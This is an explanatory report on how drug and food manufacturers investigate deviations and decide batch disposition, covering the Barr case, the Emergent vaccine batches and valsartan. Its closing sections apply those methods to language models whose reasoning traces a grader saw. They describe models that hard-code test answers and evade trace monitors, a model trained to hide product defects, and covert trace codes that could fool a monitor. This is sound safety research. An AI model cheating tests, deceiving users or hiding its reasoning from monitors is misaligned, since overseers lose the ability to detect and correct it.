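Investigators can also draw a fault tree, which shows how causes combine. Batch 118 went wrong because the screen kept the old setting, the operator overlooked it, and nobody checked. Since all three had to happen, removing any one would have prevented the error. Retraining makes an oversight less likely, whereas a screen that starts blank removes the old setting altogether.

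The investigators then look for earlier cases and find that batch 97 had the same problem seven months ago with a different operator. The company blamed human error and retrained that operator. MHRA regards repetition by different people as a clear sign that human error is not the root cause. It advises companies to conclude that human error is the cause only after ruling out everything else in the system and the process.

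Under the EU chapter, investigators who don't have enough evidence to prove a cause should identify the most likely causes and address those.

### Assessing the impact

An impact assessment establishes what the deviation did to the product. At 52 °C, some of the active ingredient in the fever syrup may have remained as crystals and sunk. The tank as a whole would still contain the right amount, but bottles filled from the bottom would be too strong and those filled from the top too weak.

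The laboratory therefore tests samples from three depths. The specification allows 90% to 110% of the labelled strength, and the results are 84% at the top, 97% in the middle and 118% at the bottom. The average is 99.7%, which is within the specification even though the top and bottom samples fail. FDA considers averages inappropriate for tests of uniformity because averaging hides the variation these tests are meant to measure.

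Batch 118 would have passed if the company had sampled only the middle of the tank. An investigator therefore has to work out what damage the deviation could do before choosing tests, because routine tests may not detect it.

### Severity, probability and detectability

The ICH guideline defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Some methods add detectability, the ability to discover that a hazard exists. An uneven dose of fever syrup is a severe hazard. Its probability depends on how often the tank runs too cold and how often that leaves crystals behind. It is easy to detect with samples from three depths but hard with a single sample.

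Companies often rate each factor from 1 to 10, with a higher detectability rating for problems that are harder to find, and multiply the three ratings. The syrup maker might get these scores:

| Possible failure | Severity | Probability | Difficulty of detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some bottles far too strong | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Label fades in sunlight | 3 | 6 | 4 | 72 |
| Slight change in taste | 2 | 8 | 5 | 80 |

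The scores rank a possible overdose equal to a faded label and below a change in taste. The ratings give only an order, but multiplying them treats a severity of 9 as three times as bad as a 3. Small disagreements also have a large effect, since raising a probability rating from 2 to 3 increases the score by half. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores, so very different problems often tie.

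Multiplying actual probabilities is sound. If one batch in 100 has an uneven dose and the tests miss one such batch in five, one batch in 500 reaches patients with the fault. The company can then consider separately how badly an overdose would hurt a child. This fits the EMA guideline's advice that quantitative estimates are useful for one consequence at a time.

The guideline describes a method that ranks failures by a relative risk score, but it also lists poorly designed scoring scales as a source of subjectivity. GMP Insiders' *Quality Risk Management in the Pharmaceutical Industry* advises treating detectability as an additional factor that cannot replace severity and probability. As a simple safeguard, the syrup maker could investigate anything with a severity of 8 or more, whatever its total score.

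### Why a passing retest does not cancel a bad result

The results for batch 118 were clear, but many are not. Suppose a laboratory tests a different batch and gets 89% when the minimum is 90%, then tests the same sample again and gets 91%. The company would prefer to use the second result.

A manufacturer that can keep testing until it gets a result it likes will eventually pass many bad batches. Suppose a batch needs a measured strength of at least 90% to pass, but its true strength is 89% and test results vary around that with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each test then has about a 16% chance of giving a pass. The chance of at least one pass is 58% in five tests and 82% in ten.

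In the Barr case, the government criticised Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs, for dismissing failing results as laboratory errors after retesting. The government considered any result outside the specification a batch failure, while Barr considered a batch to have failed only once further testing had confirmed the result.

The court accepted neither position. It called the government's approach extreme because one bad tablet in a million tested would be enough to reject a batch. But it also ruled that an investigation can't consist mainly of retests. The analyst and a supervisor first have to review the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, and document what they find.

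What a retest can show depends on the cause of the bad result:

- **Laboratory error**, such as a wrong calculation. The first result says nothing about the drug, so a limited retest can replace it.
- **Manufacturing error**, whether by an operator, a machine or the process itself. The first result is genuine, and as the court put it, "additional testing alone cannot infuse the product with quality."
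- **Unknown cause.** The company needs more extensive retesting to find out whether the result was an anomaly, and has to consider the product's history and its other tests.

The company also has to decide in advance when retesting will stop. The court thought passing three of four tests, or five of six, was not enough to overcome an unexplained bad result, but seven of eight might be. Taking a new sample from the batch is even more restricted. Unless the official method provides for it, the company needs evidence that the first sample was unrepresentative.

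FDA soon sent a summary of the ruling to its district offices and included relevant parts in its guide to inspecting quality control laboratories, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*.

FDA now calls repeated testing until a pass "testing into compliance". If the investigation finds no laboratory error, it sees no scientific basis for discarding the first result in favour of a passing retest, and all the results count in the decision about the batch. Its guidance includes several examples with a specification of 90% to 110%:

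| First result | Retests | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 90%, 91% | The average is 90%, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak |
| 80% | 85%, 105% | The average is again 90%, but the results vary so much that they may be unreliable |
| 89.5% | Seven results from 98.8% to 99.1% | The first result may not reflect the batch, if a full investigation supports this |

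In the last example, the seven retests differ by at most 0.3 points, while the first result is more than 9 points below all of them. Ordinary variation in the test cannot plausibly explain that gap. But the results don't show what caused it, and FDA doesn't allow companies to use a statistical outlier test to invalidate a chemical result. The company must also find no sign of trouble in the production records, the other tests and the history of the process. Even then, FDA says only that the quality unit "might" conclude that the first result was misleading.

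### Extending the inquiry to other batches

Section 211.192 extends the investigation to any other batches or products that the same problem may have affected. FDA points out that a company still has this duty after rejecting a batch, so rejecting batch 118 would not end the investigation.

The cause of a deviation determines which other batches the manufacturer checks. According to the court in the Barr case, a fault in the process casts doubt on other batches of the same product and on products made in a similar way. An error by a person or machine casts doubt on whatever else that person or machine handled. Because the syrup company has identified the screen as the cause, it checks every batch that followed a batch of the other syrup. If it had stopped at "human error", it would have checked only the batches that one operator mixed.

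The search is possible only because the company made records before it knew of any problem. The eCFR rules require batch records that identify the main equipment, the ingredients and the people involved, and a log of which batches went through each major piece of equipment. The company generally has to keep batch records for at least a year after the product expires and be able to determine quickly where it sent each batch.

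The tank's electronic log shows that the company made 12 batches of fever syrup directly after cough syrup in the past year. Three of them, batches 97, 104 and 118, ran at 52 °C. Nobody had noticed this about batch 104, which pharmacies received two months ago.

The company can test bottles of batch 104, because the rules also require a reserve sample of every batch. But testing a few bottles may miss a problem. If 5% of the bottles are too strong, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of including none of them. The company should therefore give the temperature log considerable weight even if all ten bottles pass.

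If a drug has an approved application, its manufacturer has to send FDA a field alert report within three working days of learning that a distributed batch may have failed its specification. The manufacturer doesn't have to send the report if it can show within those three days that the test result was invalid.

### Correcting, preventing and closing

Manufacturers base corrective and preventive actions (CAPA) on the root cause. According to ECA Academy's *The true Effort behind a GMP Deviation*, corrective actions address the cause that investigators found, while preventive actions are meant to stop the problem or similar ones from happening. The syrup company changes the tank's software so that the screen starts blank, and adds a space for the measured temperature to the batch record. As a preventive step, it checks whether the screens on its other tanks also keep old settings.

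A fix can cause new problems, so the EMA guideline suggests repeating the risk assessment after a change. With a blank screen, operators must type the temperature every time and may mistype it, so the company has the software reject any temperature outside the product's approved range.

The company also has to check that the fix works. Under the old system, three of 12 changeovers went wrong, or 25%. If that rate had continued, the chance of 12 successful changeovers in a row would be about 3%, so such a run would be fairly good evidence of improvement. Fixes for rare errors take much longer to check. If one changeover in 100 had gone wrong, the company would need about 300 successful ones in a row for similar confidence.

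The court in the Barr case required companies to finish failure investigations within 30 business days. In the final report, the company explains why it investigated, what may have caused the problem, what else the problem affected and what it did in response. The quality unit signs the report and makes a separate decision about each affected batch. Under the EU chapter, the company normally reviews each product's significant deviations once a year and checks whether the corrective actions worked. A yearly review could have linked batches 97 and 118 even if the investigators had missed the connection.

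### How investigations fail

Inspectors often find that companies have not followed this procedure properly. MHRA attributed roughly 10% of the deficiencies in its 2018 inspection data directly to poor investigations and classed some of those deficiencies as critical. The true share could be higher, since poor investigations can also underlie other deficiencies.

ECA Academy's *Production Record Review* examined 39 FDA warning letters from around 2011 and found that violations of section 211.192 were the most common for the fourth time. The academy's *Batch Record Review as GMP Deviation cited in FDA Warning Letters* traced most of the observations about record review to failures in handling deviations and CAPA. These figures are old and cover only companies whose problems were serious enough for a warning letter, so they don't show how often investigations fail across the industry.

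Manufacturers repeatedly blame deviations on human error without enough evidence. GMP Publishing's *Inadequate handling of deviations* describes a company whose employees copied batch numbers by hand before production. When a number was wrong, the company blamed the employee without checking for technical or organisational causes. It did the same after the third such deviation in three months. MHRA thinks reminding or retraining the operator is unlikely ever to work in such cases, because the real cause may be a confusing procedure, poor training or too many tasks at once.

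Other companies retest without investigating. According to an FDA warning letter reported in The Pink Sheet, Biocraft, another maker of generic drugs, disregarded a failing result for a powder blend and ran three retests from the same bottle. Such habits can last for years. FDA inspectors criticised Barr's lack of failure investigations and its unexplained retests in 1989. When they returned to its two plants in February 1992, they listed 75 criticisms at one and 47 at the other, many of which they had made before.

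Some failures are hard to see in the paperwork. MHRA has found companies that listed finding the root cause as a future corrective action, which let them close the deviation before they knew its cause. It also distrusts risk assessments written to justify a decision, because their writers tend to include only supporting evidence. A manager who wants to sell batch 118 could give the overdose a low probability rating, cite the average strength of 99.7% and produce a complete, signed report. The EMA guideline prohibits using risk management to justify a practice that the regulations would otherwise not allow, but an inspector may have to read the individual test results to discover this.

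## How manufacturers decide to release, rework or scrap a batch

After investigating a deviation, a manufacturer must decide what to do with each affected batch and record that decision, called the batch's disposition. It can release the batch or destroy it, and it may be able to repair it. Reprocessing repeats a step of the approved process, such as heating the fever syrup to 60 to 65 °C and stirring it again. Reworking uses a step outside the approved process, such as adding another solvent, so the company needs more evidence that the step does no harm. A company or regulator can also restrict a batch's use, for example to certain countries or to the duration of an emergency.

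Under section 211.165 of the US drug rules, a company must reject a product that fails its specification, but may reprocess the rejected product. Section 211.115 requires a written reprocessing procedure and the quality control unit's approval. The reprocessed batch must meet all the usual standards.

Batch 118 of the syrup is uneven in strength, so the company can't sell it as it is. Warming it again might dissolve the crystals, but it might also break down some of the active ingredient or the preservative. The company would have to test for that and measure the strength at three depths. For a cheap syrup, destroying the batch would probably be easier.

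### Certifying a batch after a deviation

In the European Union, the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) allows a Qualified Person to certify a batch after a deviation under some conditions, which MHRA's *Handling of unexpected deviations* (2016) explains in more detail:

- The ingredients, packaging and product meet every specification that the company registered with the regulator.
- The deviation was unexpected.
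- The company has investigated thoroughly, found the root cause and corrected it.
- A risk assessment based on evidence concludes that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible.

The MHRA describes a medicine labelled "store below 25 °C" that reaches 29 °C for three days on its way to Europe. Earlier studies found no problems after three months at 30 °C. The Qualified Person may consider certifying the batch if the company had designed the shipment to stay below 25 °C. If the company did not control the temperature, it can't routinely use the same studies to excuse the higher temperature, even though the medicine may be equally good in both cases.

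Under EMA's *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice*, a deviation stops being unexpected once the company discovers it. A Qualified Person may consider certifying several batches if the company made them before the discovery. After that, the company has to fix the process or apply to change the approved one. If the authorities confirm that patients would otherwise face a disruption in supply, the Qualified Person may keep certifying batches while the company works on the fix, but the risk assessment must still find a negligible effect.

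Batch 118 would therefore fail the conditions even if all its samples had passed, because the company knew about the same problem from batch 97 and had not corrected its cause.

The specifications set limits for measurements during production and for the finished product. EMA may accept a result outside an in-process limit if a risk assessment confirms that it doesn't affect the process or the product, but not a result outside the limits for the finished product. For biological medicines, such as vaccines, the Qualified Person also has to consider that departing from the approved process can affect safety and efficacy in unexpected ways.

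The MHRA does not allow certification under these provisions if the company hasn't identified the root cause. This is stricter than the rule for investigations, which lets a company address the most likely causes when it can't prove one. A company that doesn't know the cause has little basis for calling the effect negligible, since it doesn't know what effect to look for.

Even for an ordinary batch, the Qualified Person must confirm 21 points, and passing the finished-product tests is only one of them. Others include that staff carried out all the checks during production and that investigations are complete enough to support certification. Until the batch is certified, it stays in quarantine, using safeguards such as labels, separate storage or software that blocks its sale. These rules are likely to last for some time, since EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group*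 (2026) lists no revision of Annex 16 through 2028.

### Canned food that got too little heat

The US rule for canned food starts from the assumption that an under-processed lot is unsafe. It covers low-acid foods, such as beans and tuna, in which the bacterium that causes botulism can grow. Each food has a scheduled process, a combination of time, temperature and other conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Establishing scheduled processes* (2024) allows only qualified experts in heat processing to set it.

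If a lot gets less than its scheduled process, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Deviations in processing, venting, or control of critical factors* requires the company to fully reprocess it or set it aside for evaluation by a competent processing authority, an expert in heat processing who need not work for the government. If the evaluation doesn't show that the food is safe, the company must reprocess or destroy it. The company must also keep a separate file or log of such deviations and what it did about them.

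The expert doesn't mainly rely on opening cans and looking for bacteria. The usual approach is to calculate how much killing the heat did. A common approximation converts t minutes at temperature T, measured in the coldest part of the can, into equivalent minutes at 121.1 °C:

F = t × 10^((T − 121.1)/10)

Food scientists conventionally require about 2.5 equivalent minutes to control botulism. Each 0.21 minutes kills about 90% of the remaining spores, so 2.5 minutes reduces their number by a factor of about a trillion.

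Suppose the scheduled process holds the coldest part at 121.1 °C for 6 minutes, but a fault keeps it 3 °C cooler. The lot gets 3.0 equivalent minutes, half of what the company intended but still above the minimum, so the expert could conclude that the lot is safe from botulism. If the coldest part were 5 °C cooler, the lot would get 1.9 equivalent minutes, and the company would have to reprocess or destroy it. A real evaluation also counts the heating and cooling periods.

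The calculation depends on good records. In an FDA example, a computer fault stopped a company's system from producing processing logs. The supervisor relied on recorder charts instead of keeping a log by hand. The processing authority couldn't evaluate the lots, so the company had to reprocess every container.

Experts called processing authorities can sometimes deal with missing records by testing the worst case. Before heating cans with steam, operators vent the air from the pressure cooker, because air pockets can leave cold spots. If nobody recorded the temperature during venting, the processing authority can measure how evenly the cooker heats without any venting. If the cans would get enough heat even then, the missing record doesn't matter. Processing authorities only advise, though, and FDA holds the company accountable for handling the deviation properly.

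### Why a sterility test can miss contamination

Injectable drugs must be free of living microorganisms. The standard sterility test for a large batch uses 20 containers, and the sampling formula for grader inputs applies here too. If the test always detects contamination in the containers it uses, it has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of catching the problem when 1% of the containers are contaminated, and a 2% chance when 0.1% are. At 0.1%, a batch of 50,000 vials would contain 50 contaminated ones and pass 98 times out of 100.

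A passing result therefore hardly changes what a manufacturer should believe. Suppose a deviation creates a 10% chance that 0.1% of the vials are contaminated, and otherwise none are. After the batch passes, the chance of contamination is

(0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90) = 9.8%

Using more vials would help, but the test destroys them. A 95% chance of detecting contamination in 0.1% of vials would take about 3,000.

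Manufacturers of sterile drugs rely mainly on a validated process, one they have shown to work under normal production conditions. If a drug can withstand heat, the company can sterilise it in its sealed container, using a cycle it has tested against heat-resistant spores. The usual aim is a chance of at most one in a million that a container still holds a living microorganism. To show this by testing alone, the company would have to test about three million containers and find every one sterile.

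Many vaccines and other biological drugs can't withstand such heat, so the company has to sterilise the ingredients and containers separately, then fill the containers in a very clean area. It tests this process with a process simulation, also called a media fill. Operators use the normal equipment to fill thousands of containers with a nutrient liquid instead of the drug, and they include the interruptions of real production. The company then keeps the containers warm, typically for two weeks, and checks for microbial growth.

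| Share of containers contaminated | Chance that a 20-container test detects it | Chance that a 5,000-container simulation detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 39% |

A simulation can use so many containers because it doesn't use up any of the drug. But it tests the process on one occasion, so it is evidence about other batches only if the company makes them the same way.

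For the same reason, a failed simulation casts doubt on batches that have already passed their own tests. Under the EU's rules for sterile medicines, a single contaminated container means the simulation has failed. The company must then review everything it has produced since the last successful simulation, normally about six months earlier, and quarantine anything it makes on the line after the failure until it has resolved the problem. It normally needs at least three successful simulations in a row to show that the process is under control again. EMA considers such a failure a serious problem that could lead to action on products already on the market, and encourages manufacturers to notify regulators once they have confirmed it, even if they haven't finished investigating.

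Suppose the line filled 40 batches in those six months, and each passed a sterility test on 20 vials. Even if 0.1% of all the vials had been contaminated, there would be a 45% chance that all 800 tested vials were clean. Evidence about the cause would be a better reason to keep the earlier batches on the market. If the investigators find that a glove tore on a known date, the company can concentrate on the batches filled after that. If they find no cause, any batch since the last successful simulation could be affected.

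### The Emergent vaccine batches

In 2021, the FDA had to decide whether COVID-19 vaccine from a factory in Baltimore could be used. The factory's owner, Emergent BioSolutions, was making bulk vaccine for both AstraZeneca and Janssen, the pharmaceutical arm of Johnson & Johnson. In March, Janssen found AstraZeneca's vaccine virus in a batch of its own vaccine, GMP8.

Peter Marks, who led the FDA's centre for vaccines, explains in a 2021 memorandum, *Assessment of certain Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine Batches*, that in December 2020 the two production areas began to share a room for weighing and dispensing materials. Production and waste then increased. From January until 8 February 2021, staff carried some of AstraZeneca's waste through the shared room. The most probable cause was that this waste contaminated the medium, the nutrient liquid in which Janssen's cells grew.

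FDA judged each batch by the conditions when Emergent prepared its medium:

| Janssen batches | Conditions when Emergent prepared the medium | FDA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| GMP2 and GMP4, Area 2 | Little waste, with distance and time separating it from the medium | Suitable for use, June 2021 |
| GMP5, GMP6, GMP7 and GMP9, Area 2 | The same practices as for the contaminated GMP8 | Not suitable, June 2021 |
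| GMP4 and GMP6, Area 1 | After Emergent had changed the waste route and separated staff roles | Suitable for use, November 2021 |

In *Addendum #7 (for Area 1, batches GMP4 and GMP6)*, Marks (2021) again relied on factory records and on test results within specification. Two Area 2 batches have the same numbers but are different batches.

FDA refused the four batches because Janssen couldn't rule out contamination with AstraZeneca's virus, and because there was no evidence that even a low level would be harmless. FDA didn't report finding the virus in any of them. It also refused any vaccine made by mixing these batches with others. FDA might have released some of the batches if it had asked a different question, for example whether each one had passed its tests.

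The factory had also not fully complied with good manufacturing practice when it made GMP2 and GMP4. FDA accepted them after considering the public health emergency and described the supply as critically needed, but it did not authorise the factory itself. It also required Janssen and Emergent to let it share information about the batches with regulators in any country that might import them. FDA accepted two more batches in September. Its *EUA Amendment* (2021) waived the manufacturing rules for "these batches, and only these batches", while the emergency authorisation lasted.

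Other regulators were more cautious. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that Health Canada would not release vaccine it had quarantined over concerns about the factory, and that the EMA had decided not to use batches made at the time of the contamination.

The number of doses is less certain than the number of batches. Health Policy Watch's *FDA Orders Some 60 Million Johnson & Johnson Vaccines Made by Emergent* reports that the June decisions cleared about 10 million doses and, citing the New York Times, that they refused about 60 million. But *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a congressional staff report from the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, counts two other Janssen batches as roughly 30 million doses. At that rate, the four refused batches would hold 60 million doses, but the two cleared batches would hold 30 million. Yield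 varies between batches, so the 10 million figure could still be right.

By the subcommittee's count, the FDA eventually released about 180 million doses that Emergent made before production stopped in April 2021, including 15 million of AstraZeneca's. About 240 million others from that period were wasted because of poor quality control. Another 60 million AstraZeneca doses expired in quarantine, so holding a batch while waiting for more evidence can have the same result as rejecting it.

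The report also shows how easily staff can remove a quarantine label. According to an email from an outside consultant, Emergent employees removed yellow hold tags from two containers of Janssen's vaccine about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the factory in February 2021, and put them back that evening. The consultant understood that they did this to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention.

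Emergent restarted production in August 2021 after making changes that FDA had reviewed. Six of the next 15 batches, or about 90 million doses, failed. In August 2022, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported that the remaining 135 million doses would be destroyed, which brought the total waste to more than 525 million. FDA's decisions to accept particular batches therefore did not show whether the factory could make good ones reliably.

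### An impurity that nobody tested for

In the case of valsartan, a drug for high blood pressure, the manufacturer followed its intended process, but that process had a flaw. In November 2011, Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company that made the active ingredient, approved a change to its process to increase yield and reduce costs, according to PharmaCompass' *Valsartan may have been contaminated since 2011, says FDA warning letter* (2018).

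The new process could produce N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which probably causes cancer in people. The solvent dimethylformamide can break down into dimethylamine, which can react with nitrous acid to form NDMA. The nitrous acid forms when the manufacturer uses nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent. BioPharm International reports that the manufacturer had not adequately assessed whether the change could create impurities that damage DNA, or whether it needed new tests to find them.

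The specified tests covered impurities that people already expected. NDMA was not one of them, so batches could pass every test and still contain it. An AI developer has a similar problem if its tests don't cover a kind of remark that a model has stopped making.

According to FDA's *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical 11/29/18* (2018), a warning letter to the company, a customer complained in June 2018 about an unknown peak in a test meant to detect leftover solvents. The peak turned out to be NDMA. Recalls began in July, more than six years after the company had approved the change.

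Patients' health would probably never have revealed the problem with the recalled batches. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA announces commitment to resolve safety issue with ARB medications* quotes FDA's estimate that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from those batches every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer over their lifetimes. FDA thought the actual risk was probably much lower. Roughly 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, so about 3,200 of those 8,000 people would be expected to get it anyway, and one more case would be too few to notice.

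FDA had to develop new tests before it could establish which products were affected. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that NDMA was hard to detect with standard laboratory tests and that FDA scientists developed three methods for detecting it. FDA also made Zhejiang Huahai review its other ingredients, because the company might have missed impurities in those.

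FDA's leaders said that neither regulators nor industry fully understood how NDMA could form in this process. But according to Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination*, FDA later told the company that it should have anticipated the impurity, even if it had followed "current industry practice". FDA's later position seems reasonable, because a manufacturer that changes its chemistry is best placed to work out what new substances the reaction could produce.

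### When release is defensible

In these cases, releasing a batch was easiest to defend when the company or regulator knew how the deviation could cause harm and which batches it had affected, and had a test that would detect the harm. An urgent need for the product could justify accepting some remaining doubt.

| Case | How harm could occur | Which batches it reached | Ability to detect the harm | Need for the product |
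|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine shipped at 29 °C | Heat could break down the drug | One shipment, for three days | Good, from studies at 30 °C | Not needed to justify release |
| Vaccine batches FDA cleared in June | Probably waste contaminating the medium | Probably not these, because of their timing | Tests within specification | Emergency |
| Vaccine batches FDA refused in June | The same | Possibly all of these | Could not exclude contamination | Emergency |
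| Valsartan before June 2018 | Not recognised | Not known | Specified tests did not look for NDMA | Ordinary medical use |

Knowing how harm could occur matters most because the other judgements depend on it. FDA could separate the vaccine batches by date only because it had a probable cause that began at a particular time. If the virus had entered by another route, GMP2 and GMP4 might also have been exposed. Their test results offered some protection against a mistake about the cause, since testing had caught the contamination in GMP8.

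The need for a product enters the decision differently. Let p be the remaining probability that a batch is harmful, H the harm it would then do, and B the benefit of having it now instead of waiting for a replacement. On a simple comparison of expected effects, release makes sense if

(1 − p) × B > p × H

During a pandemic, B may be large enough to justify a small p, but only if there is some evidence that p is small. In June 2021, FDA judged all six vaccine batches during the same emergency and still refused four.

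The syrup company has to make this comparison for batch 104, which is already in pharmacies. The company mixed it too cold, and some bottles could be too strong even if the reserve samples test well. Parents can buy other fever medicines, so B is close to zero, and the company should recall the batch.

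## What to do with a model trained under the error

Unlike the syrup company, which could only sell a bottle or not sell it, a developer can use the same model for one job and not for another. The procedure below is an illustration that adapts the drug and food rules to language models. It does not describe what Anthropic or OpenAI does.

### Finding the affected models

The equivalent of a batch is a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. One model name can cover several checkpoints. Anthropic, for example, used early versions of Mythos Preview extensively and shared them with some outside users before the final version existed. The developer lists every checkpoint that anyone has used and finds the last one saved before the first exposed episode. Every later checkpoint is suspect, like the batches filled since a production line's last successful simulation.

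The developer then looks for related models:

- **Models trained in the same environments.** For Mythos Preview, these include Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
- **Models trained on an affected model's transcripts.** They may have inherited its omissions.
- **Models that monitor other models.** Anthropic's automated monitors for Mythos Preview ran on Opus 4.6, which had trained under the same error. Such a monitor may still flag the right episodes, but its own trace may explain its verdicts less well. Anthropic read a number of its monitors' traces and believes they are reasonably faithful.

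During the investigation, the developer stops using suspect checkpoints to write training data, since that use is the hardest to reverse. It also suspends any use in which reasoning traces are the main safeguard. Other uses can continue.

The impact assessment starts with what the grader would have penalised. In the earlier spreadsheet example, where a preference model penalised admissions of invented figures, the likely harm is that the model invents figures without mentioning it. To test for this, the developer can remove some of the source documents, so that the model can't complete the spreadsheet without inventing figures, and count how often it admits this in its trace. The developer can then run the same test on a checkpoint from before the exposure. The model might score well on a general monitorability evaluation even if it fails this test.

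### Five possible decisions

| Decision | Main cost | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model as before | Little | The graders' scores didn't depend on the traces, or sensitive tests and a comparison run show no loss |
| Keep using it, but stop counting clean traces as evidence of safety | Other safeguards, such as human review or narrower permissions | The safety argument holds even if a clean trace means nothing |
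| Return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain | Compute and delay | The developer has found every exposure, and the checkpoint predates them all |
| Repair the traces with further training | Some compute, and possible changes in behaviour | Tests that played no part in the repair show that traces reveal misbehaviour again |
| Withdraw the model | Users lose it | The other options leave too much risk |

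A developer that stops counting clean traces as evidence should still run its monitor, because an exposure weakens alarms less than it weakens clean traces. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless episodes, and the exposure has cut the share of misbehaviour it catches from 90% to 60%. An alarm used to multiply the odds of misbehaviour by 18 (0.90/0.05) and now multiplies them by 12, two-thirds as much. A clean trace used to divide the odds by 9.5 (0.95/0.10) and now divides them by 2.4, about a quarter as much.

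Retraining can repeat the fault, even though it looks like the most thorough remedy. If Anthropic had retrained Mythos Preview in April 2026, the new run might have included the sources of exposure that the company had not yet found. An earlier checkpoint can also contain habits learned from older models' transcripts.

Withdrawing a model prevents further use of it but does not remove its transcripts from the training data of its successors.

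### Repairing traces with a reward

*Monitorability Is Trainable* tests a repair that deliberately rewards traces, a practice developers normally avoid. The reward depends on how much the trace helps to predict the output, not on a monitor's verdict or whether the trace looks good.

For a task q, the model makes n attempts, each with a trace c and an output o. The reward for attempt i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | q, cᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | q, cₖ))]

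where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. The first term measures how probable the output is after its own trace. The second measures how probable the same output is, on average, after all the traces written for that task. The reward therefore estimates the information that the trace adds about the output, which is the mutual information I(o; c | q) divided by the output's length.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for a task, and one hard-codes the expected test answers. If all eight traces describe an honest solution, the cheating program is about equally probable after any of them, and its reward is close to zero. If its own trace mentions the plan to copy in the answers, the program is far more probable after that trace than after the other seven, and its reward approaches the maximum of log 8 (about 2.08) divided by the number of tokens in the program.

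A model could also get this reward by using a private code. It might begin a trace with "Okay" whenever it is about to write a cheating program, and with "Right" otherwise. The first word would then predict the output, but a reader would learn nothing from it. To discourage this, the method limits how far the model can change which outputs follow a given trace. It also caps the reward for traces that are among the most informative in their group, so training concentrates on the least informative ones.

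In one experiment, the researchers repaired a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat and evade a monitor in Anwar and colleagues' Python task. The figures after training are averages over three to five runs.

| Model | Cheated | Wrote a correct program | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After repair | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
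| After repair without the limit on changed outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| After a reward for longer traces instead | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The repair raised the g-mean² score from about 0.01 to 0.36. Guessing would score 0.25, so the repaired traces were useful but far from reliable.

The results were better for a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to hide product defects. After 700 steps of repair, it denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. But the original model had denied defects in only 0.7% of conversations, so the repair did not fully undo the change in behaviour.

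A third test used a model that training for short traces had made less monitorable. The repair recovered 56% of the average loss in monitorability on the science questions used in training, but only 24% on competition maths.

### Does the repair restore disclosure?

A repaired model's scores can improve through what the paper calls revelation or replacement. In revelation, the model still misbehaves, but its trace now shows the misbehaviour. In replacement, the model behaves differently, and its trace describes the new behaviour.

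In the Python experiment, repair increased the number of correct programs mostly by replacing the model's reasoning traces. When the researchers swapped traces between the models before and after repair, they found that the unrepaired model would also have written correct code if it had started from the repaired model's traces. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of episodes to 17%. If the monitor had caught the same share of cheating as before, the figure would still have fallen to 26% because the model cheated less.

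This is good for users, but it complicates the decision about the model. The monitor still missed 63% of the remaining cheating, so a developer could not treat an unflagged trace as strong evidence of honest work.

Some evidence suggests that the traces also became more truthful. Before the repair, the Python model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that contained the test answers. Afterwards, the trace more often described what the program did. Neither longer traces nor traces that copied the final answer explained the improvement. For the model with shortened traces, the repair also didn't meaningfully improve its control over what its trace contained, once the researchers accounted for length.

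The method would probably not restore every kind of lost remark. If a model used to mention a wish for power that had no effect on its outputs, the remark would not help to predict any output, so it would earn no reward. The method is therefore better suited to restoring evidence of cheating than to restoring the rare signs of misaligned goals that concern Redwood Research.

It is also unclear how well the repair would work on a frontier model. The paper leaves open whether the gains survive further training or attempts to evade monitoring. It also notes that the method needs more resources for long tasks with many actions. This could matter for Mythos Preview, whose exposures included computer use and office work.

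To check a repair, a developer needs tests that nobody used to design the repair. Anthropic already does something similar when it corrects other bad behaviour. It builds a simple test that recreates the problem, uses that test to develop a fix, takes the training data for the fix from a different source, and keeps its audits and monitoring out of the process. The developer should also keep the unrepaired checkpoint so that, if a better test appears later, the developer can use it to find out what the original model was hiding.

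### One model, two uses

In an invented case, a company discovers that a preference model saw its new model's traces in 3% of training episodes. Tests suggest that the trace monitor now catches 60% of harmful attempts instead of 90%. The company wants to use the model for two jobs:

- **Website code.** Engineers review every change and run tests before it goes live, and they can reverse a bad change within minutes.
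- **Overnight work on the training cluster.** The model starts and stops jobs without supervision. A simple check of its commands catches little, so the trace monitor is the main safeguard.

If the model makes A harmful attempts a year, other safeguards catch a share s of them, and the trace monitor catches a share t of the rest, the expected number of missed attempts is

A × (1 − s) × (1 − t)

The company set a limit on missed attempts for each use before it ran any tests.

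| | Website code | Overnight cluster work |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts per year | 10 | 1 |
| Share caught by other safeguards | 95% | 20% |
| Missed per year if the monitor catches 90% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Missed per year if it catches 60% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Missed per year if it catches nothing | 0.50 | 0.80 |
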